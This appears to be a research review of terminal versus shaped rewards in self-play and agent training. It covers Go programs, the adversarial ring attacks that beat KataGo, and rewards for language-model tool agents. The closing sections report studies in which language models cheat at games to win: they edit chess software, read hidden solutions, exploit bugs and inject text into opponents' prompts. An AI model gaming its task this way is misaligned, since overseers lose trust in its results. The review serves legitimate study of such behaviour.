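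A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a timeout, and each action subtracts 0.02. Acting on all 20 turns subtracts 0.4, so a player who does this has to win more than 70% of its games to do better than letting the time run out. If actions carry no penalty but a loss counts as −2, it has to win more than two-thirds. Two evenly matched players can't both win that often, so both are better off waiting.

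Wang and Soatto suggest that the game already rewarded caution and that their penalties counted it twice. They didn't test this, and the experiment is weak evidence for other reasons too. The agents with added penalties failed the project's own requirement that later versions reliably beat earlier ones, so there were no stable strategies to compare. The write-up doesn't say how many runs each reward had or how large the penalties were. The baseline was the game's full scoring system, not a reward for winning alone. The project shows that two penalties went wrong in one small game, in the way one would expect from theory. It isn't evidence against potential-based shaping, which Wang and Soatto deliberately avoided.

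### Looking for weaknesses

Neither Generals.io project trained a dedicated exploiter like those in AlphaStar's league. Straka and Schmid called their unshaped agent exploitable based on its style and what experienced players could do against it, and they left reducing exploitability to future work.

The ladder tests robustness better than AlphaStar's anonymous games did. The 2026 agent stayed the same for months, its opponents knew it was a bot, and anyone could watch its games. One of the two strongest humans played it 256 times and still lost about three games in four. The agent also won 12 of the 15 games it played against these two players after the main two-month period.

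If someone had found a repeatable way to beat the agent, a player with an ordinary rating should have an unusually good record against it. Straka and colleagues list 24 opponents with at least ten games in the two-month period. The clearest outlier never had a rating above 100 and won 9 of 21 games, while the paper's fitted curve predicts five or six wins. One such record among 24 opponents is not surprising.

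But ladder players have little reason to study one opponent. They meet it only when the matchmaker pairs them, and they usually gain rating by playing well, not by trying strange openings that might confuse a neural network. A learning program could try such openings in millions of games against a frozen copy of the agent. The eight agents from the reward experiment would suit this test because they differ only in reward and seed. Training an equally powerful exploiter against each would show whether shaping makes an agent harder to exploit or only quicker to train.

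## Go, where win-only agents are indifferent to margin and can be beaten by weak players

Researchers have trained programs to exploit some of the strongest Go programs, though nobody has reported doing this to the Generals.io agents. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. At the end, each player scores one point for every intersection their stones occupy or surround, and White typically gets 7.5 extra points for moving second. The player with the higher score wins. Most programs that learn Go by self-play are rewarded only for winning, regardless of the margin. The strongest of these play far better than any human, yet they can lose to programs that a beginner can beat.

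### How one result trains every move

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at Go in 2017 without training on human games, and its successor AlphaZero did the same in chess and shogi. *Integrating Potential-Based Reward Shaping into AlphaZero* (Boeckx and Neyt, 2026) explains how AlphaZero turns the result of a game into a training signal for every move.

For any position, AlphaZero's neural network gives each legal move a probability and forecasts the result as a value between −1 and 1. Before each move, the program runs a *tree search*, which explores possible continuations one new position at a time. In each position along the way, it follows the move with the highest priority:

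priority = Q + c × p × √(tries of all moves) / (1 + tries of this move)

Here Q is the average value of positions the search has reached through this move, p is the network's probability for the move, and c is a constant. The network evaluates each new position the search reaches, and the program includes that value in the average for every move that led there.

Suppose there are only two legal moves, the search has tried 100 continuations, and c = 1.1.

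| Move | Network's probability | Tries | Average value | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| B | 10% | 10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The next continuation starts with B. If B keeps looking better, the search will try it more and more often, and B can end up with most of the tries even though the network gave it only a 10% probability.

After the game, training moves the network's probabilities towards the share of the search's tries that each move received, and its value for each position towards the final result. A game of 200 moves provides 200 training examples, which share one result but have separate targets for the move probabilities. Those targets don't depend on who won, so the network can learn to avoid a poor move even from a game that it won. The search uses values learned from the results of earlier games, so the reward still comes only from final results.

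The values are harder to learn than the move probabilities because each game supplies only one noisy result. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, an open-source program that makes a full search on only a quarter of its moves and a quick one on the rest, so it can finish more games with the same computing power. Its network also learns to predict the final score and who will own each point on the board. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't show which part of the board was responsible, but the error in the ownership prediction does. In runs of about two days, training without these predictions took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength.

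KataGo's network learns to predict territory, which eases the credit assignment problem. The program gets no reward during the game for taking territory.

Boeckx and Neyt tested prediction and shaping on AlphaZero in the board game Othello. Their potential combined seven features, such as corners held and the number of legal moves. In one version, the search added 0.15 times the latest change in potential to the value of each new position, and the program learned slightly more slowly than ordinary AlphaZero. In another, the network only learned to predict the potential, which helped slightly but not always. Combining the two consistently sped up learning, although the advantage shrank when the program searched more before each move.

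Boeckx and Neyt suggest that a deeper search finds good moves without such guidance. But they report these results only in a chart and don't say how many runs they made, so small differences could be due to chance. Their search adds only the last change in potential and doesn't subtract it later. The guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged therefore doesn't cover the search, although the network still learns its values from the true results.

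### Half a point is enough

Suppose one move wins by half a point with probability 0.99 and another wins by twenty points with probability 0.98. If a win pays 1 and a loss −1, the expected rewards are 0.98 and 0.96. A win-only agent chooses the first move, giving up 19.5 points of margin to raise its chance of winning by one percentage point. If both moves are certain to win, their expected rewards are equal, and the agent may choose the one with the smaller margin. Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues note in *Leela Zero Score* (2022) that AlphaGo and the programs derived from it make such inferior moves near the end of games.

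This is the right behaviour if only winning matters, but it makes the program less useful to someone who wants to learn the best endgame move. It also causes trouble in handicap games, where the weaker player starts with several extra stones. When a win-only program gives those stones to a strong opponent, it forecasts an almost certain loss for nearly every move, so it has little basis for choosing the move that would reduce its deficit most.

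### Training for the score

Pasqualini and colleagues tested the common belief among Go programmers that training a program on the final score difference doesn't work. They modified Leela Zero, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero, and used a 9-by-9 board to save computing power. The program still received its reward only at the end of the game, but the reward was now the final score difference divided by 81, the number of points on the board.

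The program played 1.4 million games against itself. After every 2,000 games, the researchers trained a new network. It replaced the best one so far if it won at least 55% of 400 games between the two. The researchers therefore selected networks for winning, even though they trained them for score.

The score-trained program learned to play sensibly but stopped improving early. Pasqualini and colleagues compared it with SAI, their own program trained on wins and losses, after similar numbers of self-play games. SAI was about 1,500 Elo ahead, so the score-trained program would win about one game in 5,600. The Elo gap is a rough estimate because it comes from a chain of ratings that includes weaker versions of SAI, but it is clearly large.

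Carlo Metta, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, also beat the score-trained program in 14 of 15 games. The program had a clear advantage in several of the games it lost. It did not seem to sacrifice a few stones for a better result elsewhere, and in even positions it played to enlarge its lead rather than secure a narrow win, often with disastrous results.

Pasqualini and colleagues suggest that this overreaching could be a direct effect of training for score. They don't analyse it mathematically, but a simple example shows how it can happen. Suppose the program can either win by half a point with probability 0.99 or try an invasion that wins by 60 points with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses by 20. The invasion's expected score difference is 0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 20 = 28 points, so a program that maximises expected score gives up an almost certain win for a 60% chance of winning.

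With perfect play, maximising the score would not conflict with winning. If a player can force a lead of at least three points, the move that maximises the guaranteed score also guarantees a win. The two goals can conflict when the program is uncertain how the game will continue, as any real Go program is.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the 1,500-point gap comes from this conflict. Pasqualini and colleagues also mention the argument that training on score is unstable because a single point can change the winner. The comparison with SAI isn't fully controlled. SAI learns from wins and losses, but it models how the chance of winning depends on the score. The score-trained program needed different rules for when to stop playing, and it was trained only once.

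Score can also work better than wins as a reward, at least for a program that doesn't learn. *On the Evolution of the MCTS Upper Confidence Bounds for Trees* (2021) compared the two in Carcassonne, a board game in which players lay tiles and collect points. Two tree-search programs played each other, identical except that one used the score difference as its reward and the other used only wins, draws and losses. The score version won 48 of 50 games when it moved second and 45 of 50 when it moved first. With only 400 simulations, a score probably gives the search more information than a win or a loss because it shows how close the game was.

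### KataGo's mixed objective

KataGo combines the two goals. During its search, it maximises the expected value of

result + w × (2/π) × arctan((margin − x₀) / board width)

The result is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the margin is the program's final score minus its opponent's. Wu set the weight w to 0.5 for the first two days of KataGo's main training run and 0.4 afterwards. At the start of each search, KataGo sets x₀ to the margin its network predicts. The arctangent flattens as the margin moves away from x₀, so the score term stays between −w and w. KataGo therefore gains from an extra point or two near the expected score, but not much more from a huge win than from a large one.

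The table applies three objectives to the moves in the examples above, with w = 0.4, x₀ = 0 and a 19-by-19 board. It assumes that the first two moves lose by half a point when they don't win.

| Move | Expected win-only reward | Expected margin | KataGo's objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win by 0.5 with probability 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Win by 20 with probability 0.98 | 0.96 | 19.6 | 1.16 |
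| Win by 60 with probability 0.6, otherwise lose by 20 | 0.20 | 28.0 | 0.31 |

Each objective favours a different move. KataGo's objective favours the twenty-point win despite its slightly higher risk, but not the invasion. It would still favour the twenty-point win until the chance of winning fell to about 90%, so the score term does more than break ties. The term often has a smaller effect in real positions because KataGo averages it over the range of margins it predicts are likely.

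Wu added the score term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and playing handicap games. He also notes that it lets the program keep learning from positions where the winner is already clear. His paper doesn't report how the term affects KataGo's strength. The test without score and ownership predictions doesn't show the effect either, because the score term depends on the score predictions and Wu doesn't say whether that run kept the term.

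### A beginner that beats KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. These attackers had no access to KataGo's weights, but they could run its network on any position and used it during search to predict KataGo's replies. Training began against older, weaker versions of KataGo, so that an untrained attacker had a chance, and moved to stronger versions as the attacker improved.

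The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early. KataGo passed while some of the attacker's stones still stood in its territory. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game, and the territory didn't count under the computer scoring rules KataGo had trained with. The win was legal, so the attacker was exploiting a weakness in KataGo's play, not tampering with the environment. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, and this attacker lost every game.

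They trained a second attacker against the repaired KataGo and found a much more serious weakness. The table shows how often this attacker beat the original KataGo, which had no ban on passing. *Visits* are roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
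| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman above 128 visits. Ten million visits can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The attacker used only 600 visits, and training it took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

The attacker is nevertheless a poor Go player. It played more than 2,300 games on a public server and was ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it fairly easily. Elo ratings can't represent these results, because KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and a novice beats the attacker.

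### The ring that KataGo misjudges

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The second attacker gets KataGo to build a group that forms a closed loop, which Wang and colleagues call a cyclic group. The attacker places a few stones that look lost, and KataGo surrounds them with a ring. The attacker then gradually surrounds the ring from outside and captures it.

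In one game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move. The attacker began to surround the ring on move 74, and KataGo could have saved it until move 189. Any human playing at KataGo's usual level would have found the saving moves easily. For most of such a game, KataGo typically predicts a win with more than 99% confidence, and it often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring.

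More search helps KataGo avoid losing moves, but it doesn't fully protect it from the attack. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight. But the attacker can create traps that are harder to see in advance. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

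People can use the same method. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a Go expert, learned it from the attacker's games. Without computer help, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server. He also won after giving that program nine extra stones at the start. Other players have since reproduced the attack against several programs. The attack still takes some skill, because the player has to hold enough of the rest of the board for capturing the ring to decide the game.

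### Is the win-only reward to blame?

A win-only reward may contribute to this weakness. A program that is 99% sure of winning gains little under that reward by answering every threat to its territory. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo ignores some of the attacker's moves near the ring because it is already strong there. A program rewarded for every point might respond more often and break the trap by accident.

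But KataGo's reward included points as well as wins. Losing the ring means losing the game and many points, so both parts of the reward favour saving it. KataGo fails to save it because it misjudges the position. With a correct forecast, even a program rewarded only for winning would defend the ring.

Wang and colleagues found some evidence of this misjudgement inside the network. They compared its activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a ring and one with the ring broken. In one layer, the activity differed strongly in a few places. Later training on such positions changed the network's activity in the same places.

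Programs with a purely win-only reward have the weakness too. The attacker won 8 of 132 games (6%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (4%) against ELF OpenGo, another program modelled on AlphaZero, without having trained against either. These rates don't show that the two programs are more robust than KataGo, because the attacker was using KataGo's network to predict their moves. Pelrine beat Leela Zero without computer help when it was using 100,000 visits per move.

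Wang and colleagues also describe an attack by Timbers and colleagues on a replica of AlphaZero. The attacker won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it searched with 800 visits. This result is less striking than the attack on KataGo because the replica may have been weaker than the best human players. Still, it shows that an opponent trained directly against a strong win-only program can exploit it.

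No published experiment appears to have varied the reward while keeping the rest of the training fixed. The score-trained program of Pasqualini and colleagues can't be used for this comparison, because it plays on a 9-by-9 board and the ring attack won only on boards of at least 12 by 12. KataGo would suit such a test because a single weight controls its score term. Researchers could train one version with a weight of 0 and another with 0.4, then give an attacker the same computing power against each.

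Existing evidence shows that a reward can be impossible to farm and still produce an exploitable policy. Large rings of stones are normally very rare, so self-play gave KataGo little practice in judging them.

### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers added that practice in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. They later added more such positions. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new KataGo, even though KataGo used only 32 visits. But after further training against the new version, the attacker won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. It still relied on rings, but built them slightly differently.

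In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself.

In the other, they changed the type of network. KataGo's original network is convolutional, so it builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn to judge whether a group is safe using a local method that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it plays at the level of the best humans when it uses 32,768 visits.

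They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, version of December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, version of December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, version of May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
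| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then can't capture one in return, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. This revives a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed lost. The weakness is different from the ring, so a program protected against every kind of ring might still be vulnerable.

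The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the table won only 4% of its games when the defender used 4,096 visits instead of 512. Each defended version also learned to beat the attackers it had trained against, but it didn't learn a general way to judge rings. Attackers could beat it again by changing the ring's size or the stones inside it. Human players find all these variations about equally easy.

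The transformer result rules out convolutional networks as the only cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, since a program that always plays an equally strong opponent that judges positions the same way may never explore the situations that expose its mistakes. They don't rule out a more general problem with neural networks.

In the nine-round defence, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore propose looking for ways to find many different attacks with less computing power. They also suggest training methods like DeepNash's, which might find and remove such weaknesses automatically, or letting the program keep learning while its opponents search for an exploit. They did not test any of these proposals.

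## Language-model agents, rewarded for results or for progress

The self-play Go programs started from random weights and learned everything from their own games. A language model has learned from a huge amount of text before anyone rewards it for winning. It can read the rules of an unfamiliar game and often make a sensible first move, which makes exploration much easier. Even without special training, an open language model may complete up to about one in ten of the long computer tasks described below.

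*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the usual vocabulary to language models. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and an episode is the whole response. The reward typically comes only at the end, for example for a correct answer or for code that passes its tests, and γ is usually 1. A terminal-only reward is therefore the normal choice for language models, whereas OpenAI's Dota 2 team tried it only as a side experiment.

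### Language models that play themselves

*SPIRAL* (2025) trains a language model by self-play on short two-player text games, such as simplified poker, and rewards it for the result. Because it plays against itself, even a weak model wins some of its games. SPIRAL compares each result with an average for the same role in the same game, because a player who moves first may win more often without playing better. Training on these games improved the model's scores on tests of mathematics and reasoning.

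Long tasks with tools, such as repairing a database, pose the same problem as the games NetHack and Pokémon Red. The model has no equally weak opponent, so it may fail every time. Several 2026 projects have compared rewards on such tool tasks.

### Groups in which every attempt fails

Many trainers of language models do without a separate network that forecasts the return. Instead, they have the model attempt the same task several times and compare the attempts with each other. In the widely used method GRPO (group-relative policy optimization), each attempt gets a weight called its advantage:

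advantage = (attempt's reward − group average) / group's standard deviation

Training makes actions more likely if they come from attempts with a positive advantage, and less likely if the advantage is negative. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and earns 1 for success and 0 for failure. If one attempt succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6 and each failure's is about −0.4. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. It also learns nothing if all eight succeed, but this matters less because the model is already succeeding.

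If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all G attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)ᴳ. *TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to explain why success-only rewards work badly on long tasks. The table applies it to two group sizes.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Groups of 8 that all fail | Groups of 24 that all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 79% |
| 5% | 66% | 29% |
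| 20% | 17% | 0.5% |

The share of groups that fail completely is higher when tasks vary in difficulty. If the model succeeds 10% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the rest, its average success rate is 5%, and 72% of its groups of eight fail completely. If it succeeded 5% of the time on every task, 66% would. A group with one success is only a little more informative, because GRPO treats the seven failures alike, whether they almost finished the task or never got started.

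Trainers can discard the useless groups and draw new tasks, but the discarded attempts still use compute. Adding a network that forecasts the return doesn't solve the problem either. If almost every attempt earns 0, the network learns to forecast 0, and the returns then rarely differ from the forecast, which leaves the model little to learn from. Trainers can also mix in easier tasks, have the model imitate successful attempts first, or reward partial success, and the TravelPlanner study did all three.

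### Four rewards for planning a trip

In TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency, the model receives a request, looks up flights, hotels and restaurants with six search tools, and writes an itinerary. The itinerary counts as a success only if it obeys every commonsense rule, such as listing only places that exist in the database, and meets all of the user's constraints, such as a budget.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared four rewards on this task in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*. The last column of the table shows the score for a hypothetical itinerary that passes all the commonsense checks but meets only three of four user constraints.

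| Reward | What it counts | Reward for this itinerary |
|---|---|---|
| Success-only | 1 for passing everything | 0 |
| Semi-sparse | The same, plus 1 for each of the two kinds of check passed in full | 1 |
| Dense | The same, plus the fraction of checks passed of each kind | 2.75 |
| Dense-to-sparse | Dense, then semi-sparse, then success-only | Depends on the stage of training |

All four rewards come after the model has written its itinerary. The dense reward grades the finished plan more finely, but the model gets no reward for a useful search itself. Wu and colleagues leave rewards for individual steps to future work.

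The dense-to-sparse schedule gives partial credit while successes are rare and then withdraws it. Of the five passes through the training requests, the first two used the dense reward, the next two the semi-sparse reward and the last the success-only reward. The last pass therefore rewards only the result the designer wants, so partial credit can't distort the final training objective, though it can still affect which policy the model has reached by then.

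Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. These models almost never succeeded at first, so the researchers began by training each one to imitate 1,198 successful attempts by a larger model. They then used reinforcement learning on 1,000 synthetic requests, with eight attempts per group and the same settings for every reward. If all requests were equally hard, imitation would have reduced the share of groups in which all eight attempts failed from about 99% to 17% for the largest model.

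The table shows success rates on 1,000 test requests and average accuracy on seven sets of general-knowledge questions, which the models answered using a Wikipedia search.

| Training | Trips, 1.5B | Trips, 3B | Trips, 7B | Questions, 1.5B | Questions, 3B | Questions, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% | 11.5% | 30.7% | 41.9% |
| Success-only | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% | 21.8% | 31.6% | 38.7% |
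| Semi-sparse | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% | 25.6% | 34.2% | 42.9% |
| Dense | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% | 24.3% | 31.6% | 36.7% |
| Dense-to-sparse | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% | 16.9% | 35.0% | 41.1% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that smaller models benefit most from the dense-to-sparse schedule, that the largest does best with the dense reward, and that feedback on the outcome alone is not enough. The last conclusion seems too strong, because the success-only reward came within 1.1 to 3.3 points of the best reward at every size and ranked second at two of the three sizes. With 1,000 test requests, two equally good models can easily differ by four points by chance. Training runs also vary, and the study gives only one result for each combination of model size and reward. The clearest difference is that the largest model scored about six points higher with the dense reward than with the dense-to-sparse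 schedule.

On the general-knowledge questions, the largest model's accuracy fell from 41.9% to 36.7% after training with the dense reward. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a reward that fits one task too closely. But the success-only reward also lowered its accuracy, to 38.7%, and in the smaller models the dense reward did at least as well as the success-only one. The semi-sparse reward has the best record here, since it beat the imitation-only model at every size, though with so few runs that could be luck.

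Other training choices mattered more than the reward. Wu and colleagues' 3B model reached 49.9% success when trained on requests of mixed difficulty but only 25.9% when trained on hard requests alone, even though the dense-to-sparse schedule gave it partial credit for most of its training. For the 1.5B model, two algorithms designed to explore more raised success from 30.1% to about 37% under the semi-sparse reward, a larger gain than from any change of reward. For the 7B model, the same algorithms did slightly worse than ordinary GRPO.

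### Counting passed checks

The success-only reward probably worked on TravelPlanner because imitation had already made successes fairly common. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 122-billion-parameter model that carries out tasks in a Linux terminal, using more than 300 commands on some of them. But the first training run with a pass-or-fail reward never beat the model it started from, which had learned from examples.

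They then rewarded the model for the number of automatic checks its finished work passed. Success on 89 separate test tasks rose from 49.4% to 64.0%. The new reward seems to have had a large effect, though the training tasks may also have changed. One of the project's task collections could be scored only as pass or fail, while the runs with the new reward used a collection that the team had selected for quality.

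T1 makes only one attempt at each task, so it can't compare a group of attempts and instead uses a network to predict the return. Because the reward is the number of checks passed rather than the fraction, a task with more checks can earn more. Yang and colleagues warn that a model could exploit this reward. They removed tasks whose checks were too weak to confirm that the work was done, and watched for attempts that grew longer during training.

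### Keeping the final potential on purpose

Hu and colleagues reward the model for progress during the attempt. They created 1,170 tasks in areas such as software, data and security. In one, the model receives six months of messy retail data and has to build a clean database from it. A program generates the correct data and then damages it in recorded ways, so the trainers have a correct answer for every stage of the repair as well as for the finished work.

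From these answers they calculate a progress score Φ between 0 and 1. Each stage has a weight, and it gets no more credit than the weakest stage it depends on, so correct totals calculated from a wrong table earn nothing. If the model ruins work that it had finished, the score falls. After every turn, the model receives λ times the change in Φ. Since Φ starts at 0, the total reward for an attempt is

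R = (1 if the submitted work passes, otherwise 0) + λ × final Φ

with λ = 0.25. A success therefore earns 1.25, and a failure earns at most 0.25.

This resembles potential-based shaping, except that Hu and colleagues deliberately let the model keep the progress reward at the end of the attempt. Potential-based shaping would take it back, so every failed attempt would again earn 0 in total, and the model would again learn nothing from a group in which all attempts fail.

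They checked how often this matters by running 192 attempts at 12 versions of the retail task, half with a model they had already trained. None passed, so all 24 groups would have been useless under a success-only reward. But the final progress score varied within every group. One attempt reached a score of 1 without passing, because the model built the complete database but never submitted it.

### When the less successful policy earns more

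By letting the model keep the progress reward, Hu and colleagues give up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. If a policy passes with probability p and its failures have an average final score of Φ̄, its expected reward is

p(1 + λ) + (1 − p)λΦ̄

Two invented policies show what can go wrong with λ = 0.25.

| Policy | Passes | Average progress when it fails | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
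| Steady | 20% | 0.9 | 0.43 |
| All or nothing | 30% | 0 | 0.375 |

Training would favour the steady policy, although it succeeds less often. Hu and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible only if the success rates differ by less than

λ(1 − p₁) / (1 + λ)

where p₁ is the lower of the two rates. For the steady policy, this limit is 0.16, so a rival that passes 36% of the time or more would always earn at least as much. The limit is highest, at 0.2, when the worse policy never passes, and it falls to 0.02 when the worse policy passes 90% of the time. The distortion therefore shrinks as the model improves. With λ = 1, the limit could be as high as 0.5.

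A gap of up to 20 percentage points is still large for hard tasks. A policy that always completes the work but never submits it earns an average reward of 0.25, slightly more than the 0.2375 earned by one that passes 19% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing.

The bound also gives little information about early training. When every attempt in a group fails, the attempts differ only in progress, so the model learns only to make progress, even if λ is tiny. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on their progress score being accurate. An accurate score is easier to get when a program has generated the task from a known answer than in a game like NetHack.

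### What the success-only control found

To test the effect of the reward, Hu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the same tasks with different rewards. They then gave each version 18 separate tasks in computing and mathematics, with five attempts per task. The mean score includes partial credit.

| Training | Mean score | Attempts that fully succeeded | Tasks solved at least once | GPU-hours per training step |
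|---|---|---|---|---|
| None on these tasks | 0.25 | 6% | 6% | – |
| Success only | 0.25 | 6% | 6% | 16.7 |
| Success and progress, attempts compared as a whole | 0.28 | 6% | 6% | 10.9 |
| Success and progress, attempts compared turn by turn | 0.29 | 7% | 11% | 9.0 |

The success-only reward brought no improvement, and each training step used nearly twice as much compute as with the full method. The extra compute probably went to replacing groups in which all the attempts had earned the same reward.

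The progress reward raised the mean score, but its effect on complete successes is much less certain. The rise from 6% to 11% is one more solved task out of 18. The full method also compares attempts turn by turn, while the success-only run compares whole attempts. When the progress reward was used with whole-attempt comparisons, the model solved no more tasks than before training. So the experiment supports the claim that a progress reward lets a model learn something from tasks it can't yet finish, but it is only weak evidence that the model finishes more of them.

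Hu and colleagues also tried rewarding the current progress score at every turn instead of the change in it, which rewards the model again each turn for work it has already done. The mean score was again 0.29, but more attempts ran out of space before the model submitted its work.

A larger 27-billion-parameter model gained more from the full method. Its complete successes rose from 12% to 16% of attempts on the same 18 tasks and from 4% to 10% on a harder set. But the table of rewards covers only the smaller model, so the new tasks may account for part of these gains.

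### Told to win

In all of these experiments, the reward changes the model, but a model that has already been trained may also tamper with a game when it is simply told to win. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Palisade Research told language models to beat a chess engine and gave them access to the software that ran the game. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 often tampered with the game by default, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work.

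The chess study used a language model to judge the records of play, which can be expensive and unreliable. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by planting opportunities to cheat, so that a program can detect when a model uses one. The study used 21 text games, including Wordle, Sudoku and Battleship, and gave the model access to a simulated set of files. Depending on the game, the model could find the solution, a bug in the game's code, the opponent's private instructions, or a way to insert text into what the opponent sees.

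Roth and colleagues tested 12 models. Each model played five three-game series for every combination of game and opportunity to hack. A series counted as hacked if the model used the opportunity at least once.

| Opportunity | Average share of series hacked | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the solution | 12.7% | 0% (three models) | 56.3% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Using a bug | 34.8% | 8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 50% (Qwen3.6 Plus) |
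| Reading the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0% (five models) | 60% (GLM-5.1) |
| Inserting text for the opponent | 3.8% | 0% (seven models) | 31.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

Averaged over the four opportunities, the rates ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A low rate for one opportunity does not reliably predict low rates for the others. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro used bugs least often but was by far the most likely to insert text for its opponent. Each model's rate for bugs is based on only about 25 series, so small differences between models are unreliable.

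Five of the models also played three of the games at different levels of difficulty. Most of them hacked more often as the games got harder, for example when they had two guesses in Wordle instead of six. This makes sense if only winning counts, because a model that expects to lose by normal play gains nothing from playing well and still losing.

The models hacked less when the prompt told them to follow the rules, and less still when it explicitly forbade hacking, but they didn't stop. Telling them they would be replaced if they lost made little difference, though Claude and Gemini hacked less under such pressure. In a separate test of ten consecutive Wordle games, a model that had read the solution once almost always did so again.

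Not every case the program counted was deliberate cheating. A model may open a file while exploring or trigger a bug by accident. The standard Wordle prompt also allowed the models to use the files and didn't forbid reading any of them. But some models wrote in their reasoning that they were about to cheat, and repeated use of the same opportunity is hard to explain as an accident.

Neither study trained the models on the games they played. Some prompts promised a reward for winning, but the result of the game didn't change the model. The studies show what models may do when given the goal of winning, if the prompt and software allow it, but not that a win-only training reward caused the behaviour. The models may have learned it in earlier training on other tasks, from rewards that the researchers didn't control.

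### Would step rewards close the opening?

Suppose a trainer used one of these games for reinforcement learning, and the model could win every time by reading the solution. When it plays normally, it wins 30% of the time and makes 60% progress on average when it loses. With a win-only reward, normal play earns 0.3 on average and reading the solution earns 1, a difference of 0.7. If the trainer adds 0.25 times the final progress, as Hu and colleagues do, normal play earns 0.48 and reading the solution earns 1.25, because a solved puzzle also counts as full progress. The difference grows to 0.77, whereas potential-based shaping would keep it at 0.7.

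A progress reward reduces the incentive to tamper only when tampering skips the work. If the model changes the recorded result of an unfinished game and gets no credit for progress, it receives 1 instead of 1.25, and the gap between tampering and normal play falls to 0.52. The reward for tampering is still more than twice the reward for normal play.

Step rewards might help indirectly by making the model better at the game. Since models hack more when a game is hard for them, a model that gets credit for partial progress could learn to win normally before it finds a way to cheat. A win-only reward gives no such help in a game the model always loses, and its first win may come from cheating. This would be especially harmful in GRPO. If seven attempts lose without tampering and the eighth wins by tampering, the eighth gets an advantage of about 2.6, and training makes everything the model did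 in that attempt more likely.

But step rewards also need software to measure progress, and a model may find faults in that too. To guard against this, Hu and colleagues tried 14 ways of gaming each task and accepted it only if none earned any progress. They also kept the grading code out of the model's files and wrote the progress score separately from the final test, so that a fault in one wouldn't automatically appear in the other.

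A check on how the model plays would address tampering more directly than a reward for progress. In the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves disks between pegs and must never put a larger disk on a smaller one, the game could reject every illegal move. This would remove the opportunity to tamper by making such moves under either kind of reward. Trainers could also plant opportunities to tamper during training, like those of Roth and colleagues, and withhold the reward for a win if the model used one. But this would detect only the use of planted opportunities, so a model could avoid all of them and still use a bug that nobody knew about.
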